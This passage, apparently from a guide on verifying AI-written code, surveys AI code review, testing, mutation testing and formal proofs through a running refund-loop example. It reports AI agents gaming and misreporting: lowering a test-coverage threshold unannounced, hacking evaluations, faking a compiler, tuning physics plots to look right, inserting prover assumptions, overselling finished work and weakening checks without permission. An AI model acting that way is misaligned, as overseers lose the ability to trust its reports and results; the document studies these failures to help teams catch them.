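| Validation | Sonnet for rules, Opus for bugs | Check each finding with a new agent and drop those it cannot confirm |
| Posting | | Write one comment for each remaining finding |

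The validation step can remove a warning that cites a rule meant for a different folder, but the prompt is unclear about how often this happens. It requires validation only for findings from the two bug reviewers, yet it also gives a CLAUDE.md violation as an example and names the model that should validate it.

The prompt also tells reviewers to ignore "potential issues that depend on specific inputs or state". The refund loop pays twice only when a reply gets lost, so a bug reviewer that takes this instruction literally would not report the fault. Every reviewer receives the pull request's title and description as a guide to the author's intent. The refund description could therefore lead a model, like a human reviewer, to check only that the code matches the description.

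A reviewer can also receive other documents. Anthropic's training guide *AI in the PR review loop* has the reviewer compare each change with the specification and the plan that the team approved before the agent started. In the guide's example, a new panel on an insurer's website requests data every time the page redraws. The code looks normal, and a reviewer with only the diff couldn't tell that it breaks the plan, which requires the panel to store the data because the older system behind it can handle only 50 requests a second.

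### Advice, gates and human approval

Anthropic also sells a managed review service with the same name as the plugin. According to its guide, also titled *Code Review*, the service marks each finding as "Important" (a bug to fix before merging), "Nit" (a minor issue) or "Pre-existing" (a bug that the change did not introduce). A new violation of CLAUDE.md is a nit by default, whatever the rule is for. A team can change this in a file called REVIEW.md, which goes into every reviewer's prompt with the highest priority. The shop might write:

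```text
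## Always check
- Every retry of a payment call sends the same idempotency
  key as the first attempt. Treat a violation as Important.
```

The service never blocks a merge. Its check ends with a neutral result whether the review found serious bugs, found none or crashed. A team that wants to block merges has to write a CI job that reads the number of Important findings and fails if there are any. That job also has to distinguish a review that found nothing from one that never finished.

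A team can also make the opposite mistake of letting the model's approval replace a person's. The training guide warns that GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards a repository's required approvals. It recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people responsible for particular files, and keeping the owners' login details away from agents.

Cost limits how often a team can run such reviews. Anthropic says a managed review costs $15 to $25 and takes 20 minutes on average. A team can have the review run again after every push (an upload of new commits), but it pays for each run. An agent that addresses review comments one at a time could push many times a day.

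### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose the shop checks 100 changes against 20 rules each, for a total of 2,000 checks. If 2% of these checks involve a violation, there are 40 violations and 1,960 checks where the code complies. The table compares two settings of a hypothetical compliance agent, one that reports most suspected violations and one that reports only high-confidence ones.

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
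|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False alarms per 100 compliant pairs | 3 | 0.5 |
| Violations found | 32 | 24 |
| Violations missed | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms | 59 | 10 |
| Precision | 35% | 71% |

With the lenient filter, the agent finds 80% of violations and judges 97% of compliant pairs correctly, but about two thirds of its warnings are wrong. Compliant pairs are so common that the 3% it misjudges outnumber the violations it finds. The strict filter doubles precision but also doubles the number of missed violations.

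False alarms cause more trouble when the agent acts as a gate, because a single one can block a change. If they occur at random, the lenient filter would block 46% of the changes that break no rule, and the strict filter about 10%. Each rule added to the list makes this worse because it adds another chance of a false alarm.

The shop can use different settings for different rules. It makes sense to report even weak suspicions about the idempotency rule, because a missed violation can cost the shop money, while a missed naming violation costs almost nothing. Sending the warnings to the coding agent first would save people time, but Lunghi and colleagues saw models break working code in response to false alarms.

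### How many wrong changes AI reviewers let through

Research on AI reviewers mostly measures how well they find bugs, not how well they enforce written rules. Sharma's test of ContextCov is an exception. In that test, a model reviewer did worse by ContextCov's own measure than putting the rules in the agent's prompt.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports how often AI reviewers miss bugs and how often they raise false alarms. Three Claude models reviewed the same 90 patches, which coding agents had written for the Python web framework Django. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, so a team relying on those tests would have merged them. Stricter tests and a later recheck of every label showed that 55 of the patches were wrong. Each model received the original bug report or feature request,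 the code and the patch. It could run commands and write its own tests, but had no internet access.

Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest models. A few of the rejections counted for Haiku were verdicts in an unreadable format.

| Model and effort | Wrong patches rejected (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
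|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 (33%) | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 (53%) | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 (55%) | 2 | $0.120 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 (22%) | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 20 (36%) | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 (49%) | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. However, moving Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches without more false alarms, which a confidence filter cannot do, for about five cents a review. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

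The true miss rate is probably lower than 45%, because it is debatable whether many of these patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check whether the original request required the behaviour that the strict tests looked for. The request clearly required it for only six of the 55 patches, and did not for 32. Reviewers caught more of the patches where the requirement was clear. A person should repeat this check, because Opus 5.5 was also one of the models under test. Shen and Zhang work for a company that builds review gates of this kind, but their results do not show such gates in a good light.

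The reviewer's usefulness also depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. By the stricter tests, 16.7% of agents' passing Django patches are wrong. At that rate, screening by Opus at medium effort would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83.3% to 90.9%, and about 65% of its rejections would be right. If only 2% of patches were wrong, about 16% of its rejections would be right. The 65% and 16% figures depend on an uncertain false-alarm rate, since Opus rejected two of 35 correct patches, which is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 19%.

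### What developers do with the comments

In practice, nobody knows which changes are wrong, so companies and researchers count comments and responses. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its reviewer. This figure, which comes from the reviewer's maker, shows that many more changes now get some criticism, but it doesn't measure how much of that criticism is correct.

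How often developers adopt suggestions is a rough measure of their value. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Many contained suggested replacement code that the author could accept. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people but 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents.

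The gap doesn't mean that five out of six AI suggestions were wrong. For a sample of 383 rejected ones, the researchers sorted the reasons that people gave in the discussion:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggested code was incorrect | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer said it was fixed, but no matching commit exists | 11.2% |
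| The developer preferred another style or approach | 10.2% |

Adoption rates understate how often AI reviewers correctly identify a problem, because developers sometimes fix the problem another way instead of adopting the suggestion. Human reviewers also choose their suggestions more carefully. They offered replacement code in 21% of the conversations they started, compared with 57% for AI agents.

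Adopted AI suggestions added an average of 0.24 lines of code each, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. They also raised cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through a program, by an average of 0.04, while human suggestions lowered it by 0.06. Zhong and colleagues advise developers to review adopted AI suggestions carefully to keep the code maintainable. But 38% of AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a condition, so the difference could come from the kind of problem rather than the quality of the solution. The kind of problem does not explain the adoption gap, since developers adopted only 16.7% of the AI's suggestions about defects, compared with 53.7% of people's.

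AI and human reviewers also wrote different kinds of comments. Over 95% of AI comments pointed out a defect or suggested an improvement. People often asked questions too, and 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agents' code tried to understand the change. A question like "Why does each attempt need its own key?" could expose the refund fault even if the person asking didn't suspect a problem.

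These results provide little evidence about agents that review other agents, because only 928 of the 155,397 conversations that AI reviewers started concerned code written by an agent.

### When the same product writes and reviews the code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents in public data from January 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review by an AI. The number with such a review rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 by the third. The share reviewed by an AI was about 35% in the sample that Duma and colleagues studied, perhaps because it covered only the more popular repositories.

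The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of the 248,641 pull requests. A different product reviewed 45,269, and some had both kinds of review. Copilot reviewed 96% of its own pull requests that had an AI review, but other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's and Cursor's.

Of the four products that reviewed both their own pull requests and others, three left 58% to 65% more comments on their own. A small number of heavily discussed pull requests caused most of that difference. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, or measure whether any comment was correct. Products also don't correspond one-to-one with models, since two products can use the same model and one product can use several.

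### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most when it catches the faults the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 9% of faults (30% of 30%) get past both. If they miss the same faults, 30% still get through.

Repeating a review with the same model seems closer to the second case. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. A larger sample would probably show some changed verdicts, but the true rate is unlikely to exceed 16%. Shen and colleagues also tested three extra patches, two of them wrong. All three models accepted both wrong patches at every effort setting, 18 reviews in total, though all the models came from one company.

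*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Reviewers from several model families looked for the 150 errors. The table compares two reviews by Claude in new sessions with one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The last row is calculated from the number of errors each review found alone.

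| | Claude and Claude | Claude and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 64 (42.7%) | 85 (56.7%) |
| Errors missed | 86 | 65 |
| Misses expected if the two reviews were independent | 71 to 76 | 54 |

The first Claude review found 56 errors. Adding another Claude review found only eight more, while adding the GPT-5.4 review instead found 29 more. Both pairs of reviews missed more errors than independent reviewers would have, probably because some errors are hard for any model to find. The plugin's two compliance reviewers are both Sonnet models with the same instructions, so the second may add little.

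The mixed pair in the table was the best of those that Song tried, but even the worst mixed pair found 44.7% of the planted errors, slightly more than the best pair of Claude reviews. This could be because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer than Claude, rather than because the pair combined two different models. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the best mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. On code alone, Claude did better than GPT-5.4 when both had the same information, so much of the mixed pair's advantage may come from the tutorials and scripts. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

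Song also tested whether a reviewer needs a separate session. Claude reviewed its work about as well in the conversation that had produced it as in a new one, but a second review in the same conversation was significantly worse than a review in a new one. Starting a new session is still sensible and takes little effort, although a model will miss most of the same errors there.

Review by a different model can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming puzzles, then review each other's solutions and their own. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return a final program, either unchanged or corrected.

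| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review GPT-5.5's code rather than the reverse. Newer models have replaced both, so the general pattern is more useful than the specific pairing. The reviewer's quality mattered at least as much as its independence. GPT-5.5 gained almost 13 points by reviewing its own work, while Claude's work got worse when a model weaker at writing code revised it. A compliance agent that only comments can't break the code by itself, but a bad comment still can if the coding agent applies every comment automatically.

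Using a different model also cannot make up for a missing rule. Zietsman (2026) argues in *The Specification as Quality Gate* that a reviewer without an outside reference for what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. To test this, Zietsman planted violations of industry-specific conventions and had four AI tools review each faulty function five times. One function allowed a code for the external cause of an injury as a patient's main diagnosis, which medical coding rules forbid. None of the 20 reviews caught it. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught the error in all five of its reviews, while Claude wrongly identified the swapped values as the official ones in all five.

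The experiments are very small, and Zietsman designed the faults to test the argument. The most useful result may be one found by accident. In one experiment, the descriptions inside the functions originally stated the industry conventions, so the reviewer was just comparing the code with them. After Zietsman replaced them with neutral descriptions, the reviewer missed one of the five faults, a wrong method of calculating interest rates, in every review. The shop is in a similar position. Its payment company publishes how idempotency keys work, so a good model may well recognise the fault in the refund loop without help. The model is much less likely to catch a violation of an unwritten convention known only to the shop's developers, and a second model from another company would lack the same information.

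## Checking outputs and tests instead of the source code

A person can judge a program without reading its code by deciding what it should do, running it and checking the result. This is easier than reading 600 lines of unfamiliar code, but it covers only the cases somebody tries.

### Five checks in place of reading the code

An independent software engineer who programs with Claude Code stopped reading the code it writes in November 2025. The engineer still discusses each task with the agent and reads its plan, then relies on five checks of the finished work.

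The first check is a walkthrough. The agent writes a script that calls the real code with a range of example inputs and lists the results in a file that a person can read from top to bottom. For the refund change, the file might contain:

```text
€80 order, refund €80                          paid €80   1 request
€80 order, refund €30                          paid €30   1 request
€80 order, refund €90                          refused    0 requests
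€80 order, refund €30, first request times out paid €30   2 requests
```

If the agent had misunderstood partial refunds and returned 30% of the price, the second line would show €24 and the developer would probably notice. But the engineer treats a walkthrough as evidence of what the agent intended to build, which may differ from what the code does. The agent picks the examples and decides how to present the results. The last line above looks reassuring only because the agent simulated a timeout in which no money moved.

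Next, the agent reviews its own work. It tidies the code, writes and runs tests, tries the feature in a browser, and repeats this until it finds nothing major to change. A separate Claude session then reviews the pull request while CI runs the tests. Both sessions use the same product, so the second may well miss the same faults, as Song's repeated Claude reviews did.

Every few days, the engineer puts the merged changes on a staging server, a copy of the live system that customers don't use. A group of small Claude models clicks through the site there and sometimes finds real bugs, but also raises many false alarms. After release, Claude does the last check by reading the day's logs from the server and from outside services such as the payment company.

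Testing on the staging server would probably miss the refund fault, since a payment company's test system normally replies in time. The log check could reveal the double payment, but only after it had happened.

The engineer merges five to ten pull requests a day this way but does not report how many faults reached users. A newer model later reviewed a whole project and found 35 issues, some of them serious, so the routine had probably let some faults through.

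### A test that the refund loop passes and one that it fails

Most tests are example-based, meaning each one tries a single chosen input. In the agent's retry test, the fake payment company never pays before a timeout. The faulty refund loop passes this test, which checks that the customer received €30 once and that both requests carried a key.

The test below uses a more realistic fake, which pays the first refund and then loses the reply:

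```python
class FakeProvider:
    def __init__(self):
        self.calls, self.paid, self.replies = 0, [], {}

    def post(self, path, body, headers, timeout):
        self.calls += 1
        key = headers["Idempotency-Key"]
        if key not in self.replies:
            self.paid.append(body["amount"])
            self.replies[key] = "refunded"
        if self.calls == 1:
            raise Timeout()        # paid, but the reply is lost
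        return self.replies[key]

def test_lost_reply(monkeypatch):
    fake = FakeProvider()
    monkeypatch.setattr(payments, "provider", fake)
    payments.send_refund("payment-17", 3000)    # €30 in cents
    assert fake.paid == [3000]
```

The faulty loop makes the fake company pay twice, so the list `paid` contains two refunds of €30 and the test fails. The corrected loop passes.

A reviewer could discover that this test was missing without opening `send_refund`, by reading the few lines of the agent's fake payment company and asking whether a timeout always means that no money moved. In *How I've been using Claude Code*, MacIver describes a team that works on Hegel, a testing tool, and reviews an agent's tests at least as thoroughly as the rest of its code, which two people still read.

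### Property-based tests and trusted versions

A property-based test states a property that should be true for every input, and software generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. For refunds, the property could be that a successful refund pays exactly once and a failed one pays nothing.

The refund function makes up to three attempts, and each reply can arrive or get lost, which gives eight patterns. The faulty loop pays too much in the four patterns where the first reply gets lost. The corrected loop never pays twice, but it still breaks the property if all three replies get lost, because it pays the customer and then reports that the refund failed. An employee who saw that message and started the refund again would send a new key and pay a second time. The lost-reply test doesn't cover this case, and a developer writing examples by hand could easily overlook it.

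The generated inputs are useful only if the fake payment company behaves realistically. With the agent's fake, the faulty loop would pass no matter how many amounts the software tried.

MacIver describes relying almost completely on tests to check a component Claude wrote for drawing random samples. MacIver only skimmed the code but kept inventing new tests, all of which the component eventually passed. MacIver considers it solid but has not yet had a practical use for it.

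When an older program does the same job, developers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences, without working out the expected results by hand. This method suits rewrites better than new features like the shop's refunds, which have no earlier version.

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, describes eight projects in which researchers used agents on scientific software. Agents did best when the researchers could compare the results with an external reference, such as an existing program's output. In one project, an agent rewrote STAR, a widely used genetics program with more than 20,000 lines of code. On 10,000 short pieces of yeast RNA data, the two versions agreed in more than 99.8% of cases. Small invented datasets made the work faster, but real data repeatedly revealed cases the invented data didn't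 cover. In seven of the eight projects, contributors also had to judge for themselves whether the work was finished, because the agents' own assessments were unreliable.

The comparison also has to measure the right thing. *Tests All Passed, But AI Still Wrote Wrong Code*, a commentary on these projects, describes a rewritten statistics package with a near-perfect overall correlation of 0.991. When researchers tried it on data with known answers, 11 of the 14 values it estimated fell outside the permitted error. A faithful copy will also reproduce any faults in the trusted program.

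### Checking whether the tests notice faults

Teams often measure tests by coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. MacIver's team set a minimum of 100%, but Claude decided this was impractical and lowered the minimum to 30% in one project, which the team noticed only later. The team now uses a script that lets the number of untested lines fall but not rise. Claude is not allowed to change the script without permission, and MacIver says this works most of the time.

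Full coverage would not expose the refund fault, because the agent's tests already run every line involved in a retry. Coverage measures whether a line ran, not whether a test would fail if the line were wrong.

Mutation testing measures this more directly. A tool inserts one small fault into the program, such as a deleted line or a changed number, and runs the tests. If they still pass, they don't check whatever the fault affected. The tool removes the fault and repeats the process with another. This table shows what would happen with four faults in the corrected refund function:

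| Inserted fault | Agent's tests | Lost-reply test |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt instead of three | Fail | Fail |
| No key in the request | Fail | Fail |
| New key for every attempt | Pass | Fail |
| Same fixed key for every refund | Pass | Pass |

If the tests pass on code with an inserted fault, they have missed the fault. The agent's tests miss the third fault, which is the one in the original refund change. Ordinary mutation tools don't usually move a line into a loop, so a developer might have to insert that fault by hand.

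Even the better test misses the fourth fault, which in production would make the payment company treat every refund after the first as a retry and pay nothing. To catch this, the shop needs another test that refunds two customers and checks that both receive their money.

Mutation testing takes time because the tests have to run again for every inserted fault. Some faults are harmless, such as a slightly longer wait between attempts, so somebody has to decide which of the faults the tests missed matter. The method is still a good way to check tests an agent wrote, since it does not depend on the agent's opinion of them.

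### Visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs to find out how far passing tests can overstate quality. The researchers' own versions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

The agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering a single feature. For a database, one test might combine two tables and another might group the results. The hidden tests used several features together, which the specification also required. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap by subtracting the percentage of hidden tests a program passed from the percentage of visible tests it passed. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

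Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but the gaps were often large. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, the average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. Larger programs had larger gaps, and the 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size.

That figure describes the worst runs, and size alone predicted the gap poorly (R² = 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The figure is therefore not a sound estimate of the gap for a particular program, let alone for a 600-line change to an existing one.

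Three of the programs show how differently a gap can arise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database whose features did not work together | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| "Compiler" that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier, genuine attempt at the same compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |

The software managing the attempts chose the fake compiler over the genuine one because it selected programs by their visible score. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent scores well on a measure without achieving the measure's purpose. But deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures resembled the database, where the agent built each feature separately and did not connect them properly. The gap is therefore better evidence that visible tests overstate quality than that agents cheat.

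Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but has no feedback on that part.

More capable models had smaller gaps, so current agents would probably do better on the same 30 programs. But the shop's tests are weaker than SpecBench's in one respect, because the agent wrote them itself. When Codex misread a rule in Dhuri's experiment, it wrote tests with the same mistake.

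### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models. Most of the pull requests had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The study expanded on METR's *Research Update* (2025), which compared test scores with manual review on 18 tasks.

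The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some rejections therefore reflect differences of opinion between maintainers. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. That is much higher than the 16.7% of passing Django patches that failed the stricter tests Shen and colleagues used. The projects and models differed, but the rate is higher partly because maintainers also reject code that works.

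The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, which human contributors normally do, so the study doesn't show that agents cannot produce acceptable code. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and current models may do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The tasks were also small, with human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average.

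### False successes on long tasks

An agent may also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it or finding the expected answer instead of doing the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours were illegitimate. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes these as runs in which the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

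Such cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for that model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

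These figures come from evaluation tasks, so they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary programming. But they are a good reason for teams to look more closely at passing results on long tasks, especially if the agent could edit the tests or find the answers. Hidden tests remove the easiest opportunities to cheat.

### How often agents oversell their work

A developer who does not read the code may depend on the agent's account of what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, looked for overselling in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce defines overselling as making the work seem better, more complete or better tested than the session's record supports.

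A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session. It collected the agent's claims and searched the record for evidence, such as test results and error messages. A claim counted as overselling if the record contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something it had never checked. The refund agent's actual description would not count, but "verified that retries never pay twice" probably would if the agent had run only its own tests.

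| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The first set comes from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in the project. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link as "Verified working" although the link was on a login-protected page that the agent could not open.

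The 34.7% counts every session with at least one misleading claim, even if the claim concerns a minor point or the agent corrects it later, so it does not mean that a third of agents' statements are false. This also helps explain why the rate is higher than the 1.7% of pull request descriptions that Gong and colleagues found clearly inconsistent with the code. They compared one description with the diff, while Transluce's judge read every message and could check whether the agent had run the tests.

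Transluce doesn't explain why the two rates differ so much. One of several plausible causes is session length, since an agent has more chances to make a misleading claim in a longer session, and Transluce's own sessions may be shorter than those in *SWE-chat*, which average about ten user prompts. If each reply had a 4% chance of containing a misleading claim, about a third of ten-reply sessions would contain at least one, compared with 4% of single-reply sessions.

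The kind of work probably matters too. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that such problems are more common when agents work alone for a long time on tasks that are difficult or hard to check. The models may also have differed. Opus 4.6 ran 78% of the judged SWE-chat sessions, but Transluce doesn't break down its own sessions by model. Within SWE-chat, the rate was 34.5% for Opus 4.6 and 17.4% for the newer Opus 4.7, but only 46 sessions used Opus 4.7, and its users may have given it different work.

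The judge could also be wrong. Transluce refined the judge's instructions by checking samples by hand, and a second model reviewed the cases marked severe but not the milder ones, which make up nearly all of the 34.7%. A team would learn more about how far to trust its agents' summaries from checking a sample of its own sessions than from either figure.

Transluce also looked for agents that weakened tests, reviews or other checks without permission. It found this in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions (1.9% severe) and 0.7% of its own sessions (none severe). One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, perhaps because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules for an agent to break.

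An agent's report can be wrong about the central point of its work. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, told an autonomous program to keep its training and test data separate while it learned to recognise live versions of the same song. The program reported a clean separation, but it had paired the recordings and then split the pairs, so the same recording could appear in both a training pair and a test pair. Its score fell after Meiklejohn corrected this. A short check for recordings that appeared on both sides would have caught the error immediately.

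### A physics calculation with convincing plots

Research code is especially hard to judge by its output because often nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation using only text prompts. The calculation predicts the shape of the debris when electrons and positrons collide. Claude soon produced a professional-looking draft with plots that matched expectations.

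Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, read the draft closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. For a plot of the prediction's uncertainty, it had left out one source because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

A later draft still had a mistake in the formula on which all the other results depended. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. The final, correct plot looks so similar to the faked one that even an expert could not have told them apart by eye.

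Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. They caught some of Claude's errors, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Standard cross-checks in the field, such as comparing the result with a simpler calculation where the two should agree, exposed more bugs. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run, but Claude then did each one in about five minutes.

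## Checking code against specifications and proofs

A specification can cover every case, while tests and cross-checks cover only the cases somebody runs. Specifications are also usually much shorter than the code, so a team can review them closely and rely more on software to check the code against them.

The least strict kind is a list of acceptance criteria, the conditions a change has to meet before the team accepts it. For the refund change, the shop might write:

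```text
- One refund request pays the customer at most once, even
  if the payment company's reply never arrives.
- The refunds on an order never add up to more than the
  customer paid.
- If a refund fails, the employee sees the reason.
```

Anyone at the shop can review this list in a minute, and the first criterion rules out the faulty retry loop. But a person or a model still has to judge whether 600 lines of code satisfy the list. The list also doesn't cover some cases, such as what the employee should see when every reply gets lost and nobody knows whether the money was sent.

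### Verifiable literate programming

Another approach is to translate the finished code into structured English and have the user check the translation. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed this for Python in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, partly for people who cannot program. The term "verifiable literate programming" comes from literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea that programmers should write programs for people to read as well as for machines to run.

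A model's free-form summary could omit the one detail that matters. Here, software parses the code and applies fixed translation rules to each loop, condition and assignment. The refund loop would come out roughly like this:

```text
For each attempt in range(3),
    generate random identifier then return to key
    post refund with payment_id, amount, key, timeout = 5
```

Fixed rules can't translate every library call into readable English, so a model describes the rest with phrases such as "generate random identifier". The rules still determine where each line goes, so the text shows the key being generated inside the loop. A reader who knows that retries should share a key could spot the fault without knowing Python.

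The user doesn't have to read the whole text. A model splits the original prompt into requirements, and the software matches them with lines of the text. The model looks for requirements without a matching line, lines without a matching requirement, and pairs that disagree. It highlights suspicious lines and asks a question about each, such as whether every attempt should have its own key. The user can accept the suggested fix, keep the line or write a comment. The software then updates the code and the text, and the cycle repeats until the user approves.

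Finally, a model checks the library calls, and the tool CrossHair searches for inputs that violate properties the user has approved, for example that a sorting function returns its items in order. CrossHair does bounded model checking, which covers all possible runs of a program up to a set limit, while a property-based test covers only the inputs it generates.

Yuan and colleagues first studied how many bugs such a text can reveal. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 148 difficult tasks, and two programmers examined about 200 bugs from each model. The programmers judged that a reader could recognise 82% to 83% of the bugs from the text. Real reviewers would probably recognise fewer, since these programmers also had the tests and error messages and knew there was a bug. Of the recognisable bugs, 44% to 47% arose because the prompt left out a detail and the model made a plausible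 guess. The refund fault is similar, because the house rule does not specify what should happen on a retry.

In the main evaluation, the method raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. However, language models with access to the correct solution stood in for users, so the results represent a user who already knows exactly what the program should do.

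The study with real people had only eight participants, half of them programmers. Each did eight tasks, two with this method and six with three rival methods. Participants rated this method highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it, although it slowed them down on short tasks. The model's first attempt had failed on all eight tasks, so the study doesn't show how often users would break code that was already correct.

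Longer changes could also produce too many questions. With GPT-5.4, the method generated roughly one question for every four lines of code, which would mean 130 to 160 questions for the refund change. A reviewer who has to answer that many may start approving suggestions without thinking.

### What a prover checks

The strictest kind is a formal specification, which expresses a requirement in mathematical language. A program called a prover can then check whether the code satisfies it for every possible input. This function is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and covers the shop's second criterion:

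```text
method Refund(paid: int, refunded: int, amount: int)
    returns (total: int)
  requires 0 <= refunded <= paid
  ensures total <= paid
{
  if 0 < amount <= paid - refunded {
    total := refunded + amount;
  } else {
    total := refunded;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before the function runs, and the `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. The prover checks both paths through the code. If the new refund fits, `amount` is at most `paid - refunded`, so the new total is at most `paid`. If it doesn't fit, the total stays at `refunded`, which the precondition already limits to `paid`. The proof covers every whole number, while a test covers one set of amounts.

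Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Nobody has to read the proof, and the model can write nonsense in it without doing harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

A person still has to read the `requires` and `ensures` lines. A body containing only `total := 0` would also satisfy the postcondition, and the shop would lose track of every earlier refund. A second postcondition should define the new total exactly. The property also doesn't rule out the original fault, because the two €30 refunds add up to less than the €80 paid.

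Someone must also check that the agent has not added assumptions. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes models that cheated with `assume`, a statement that makes the prover accept a claim without proof. In one example, a model assumed the postcondition it was supposed to prove. To address this, the study uses a program that looks for assumptions the model has added. A team could run this program in CI.

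### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

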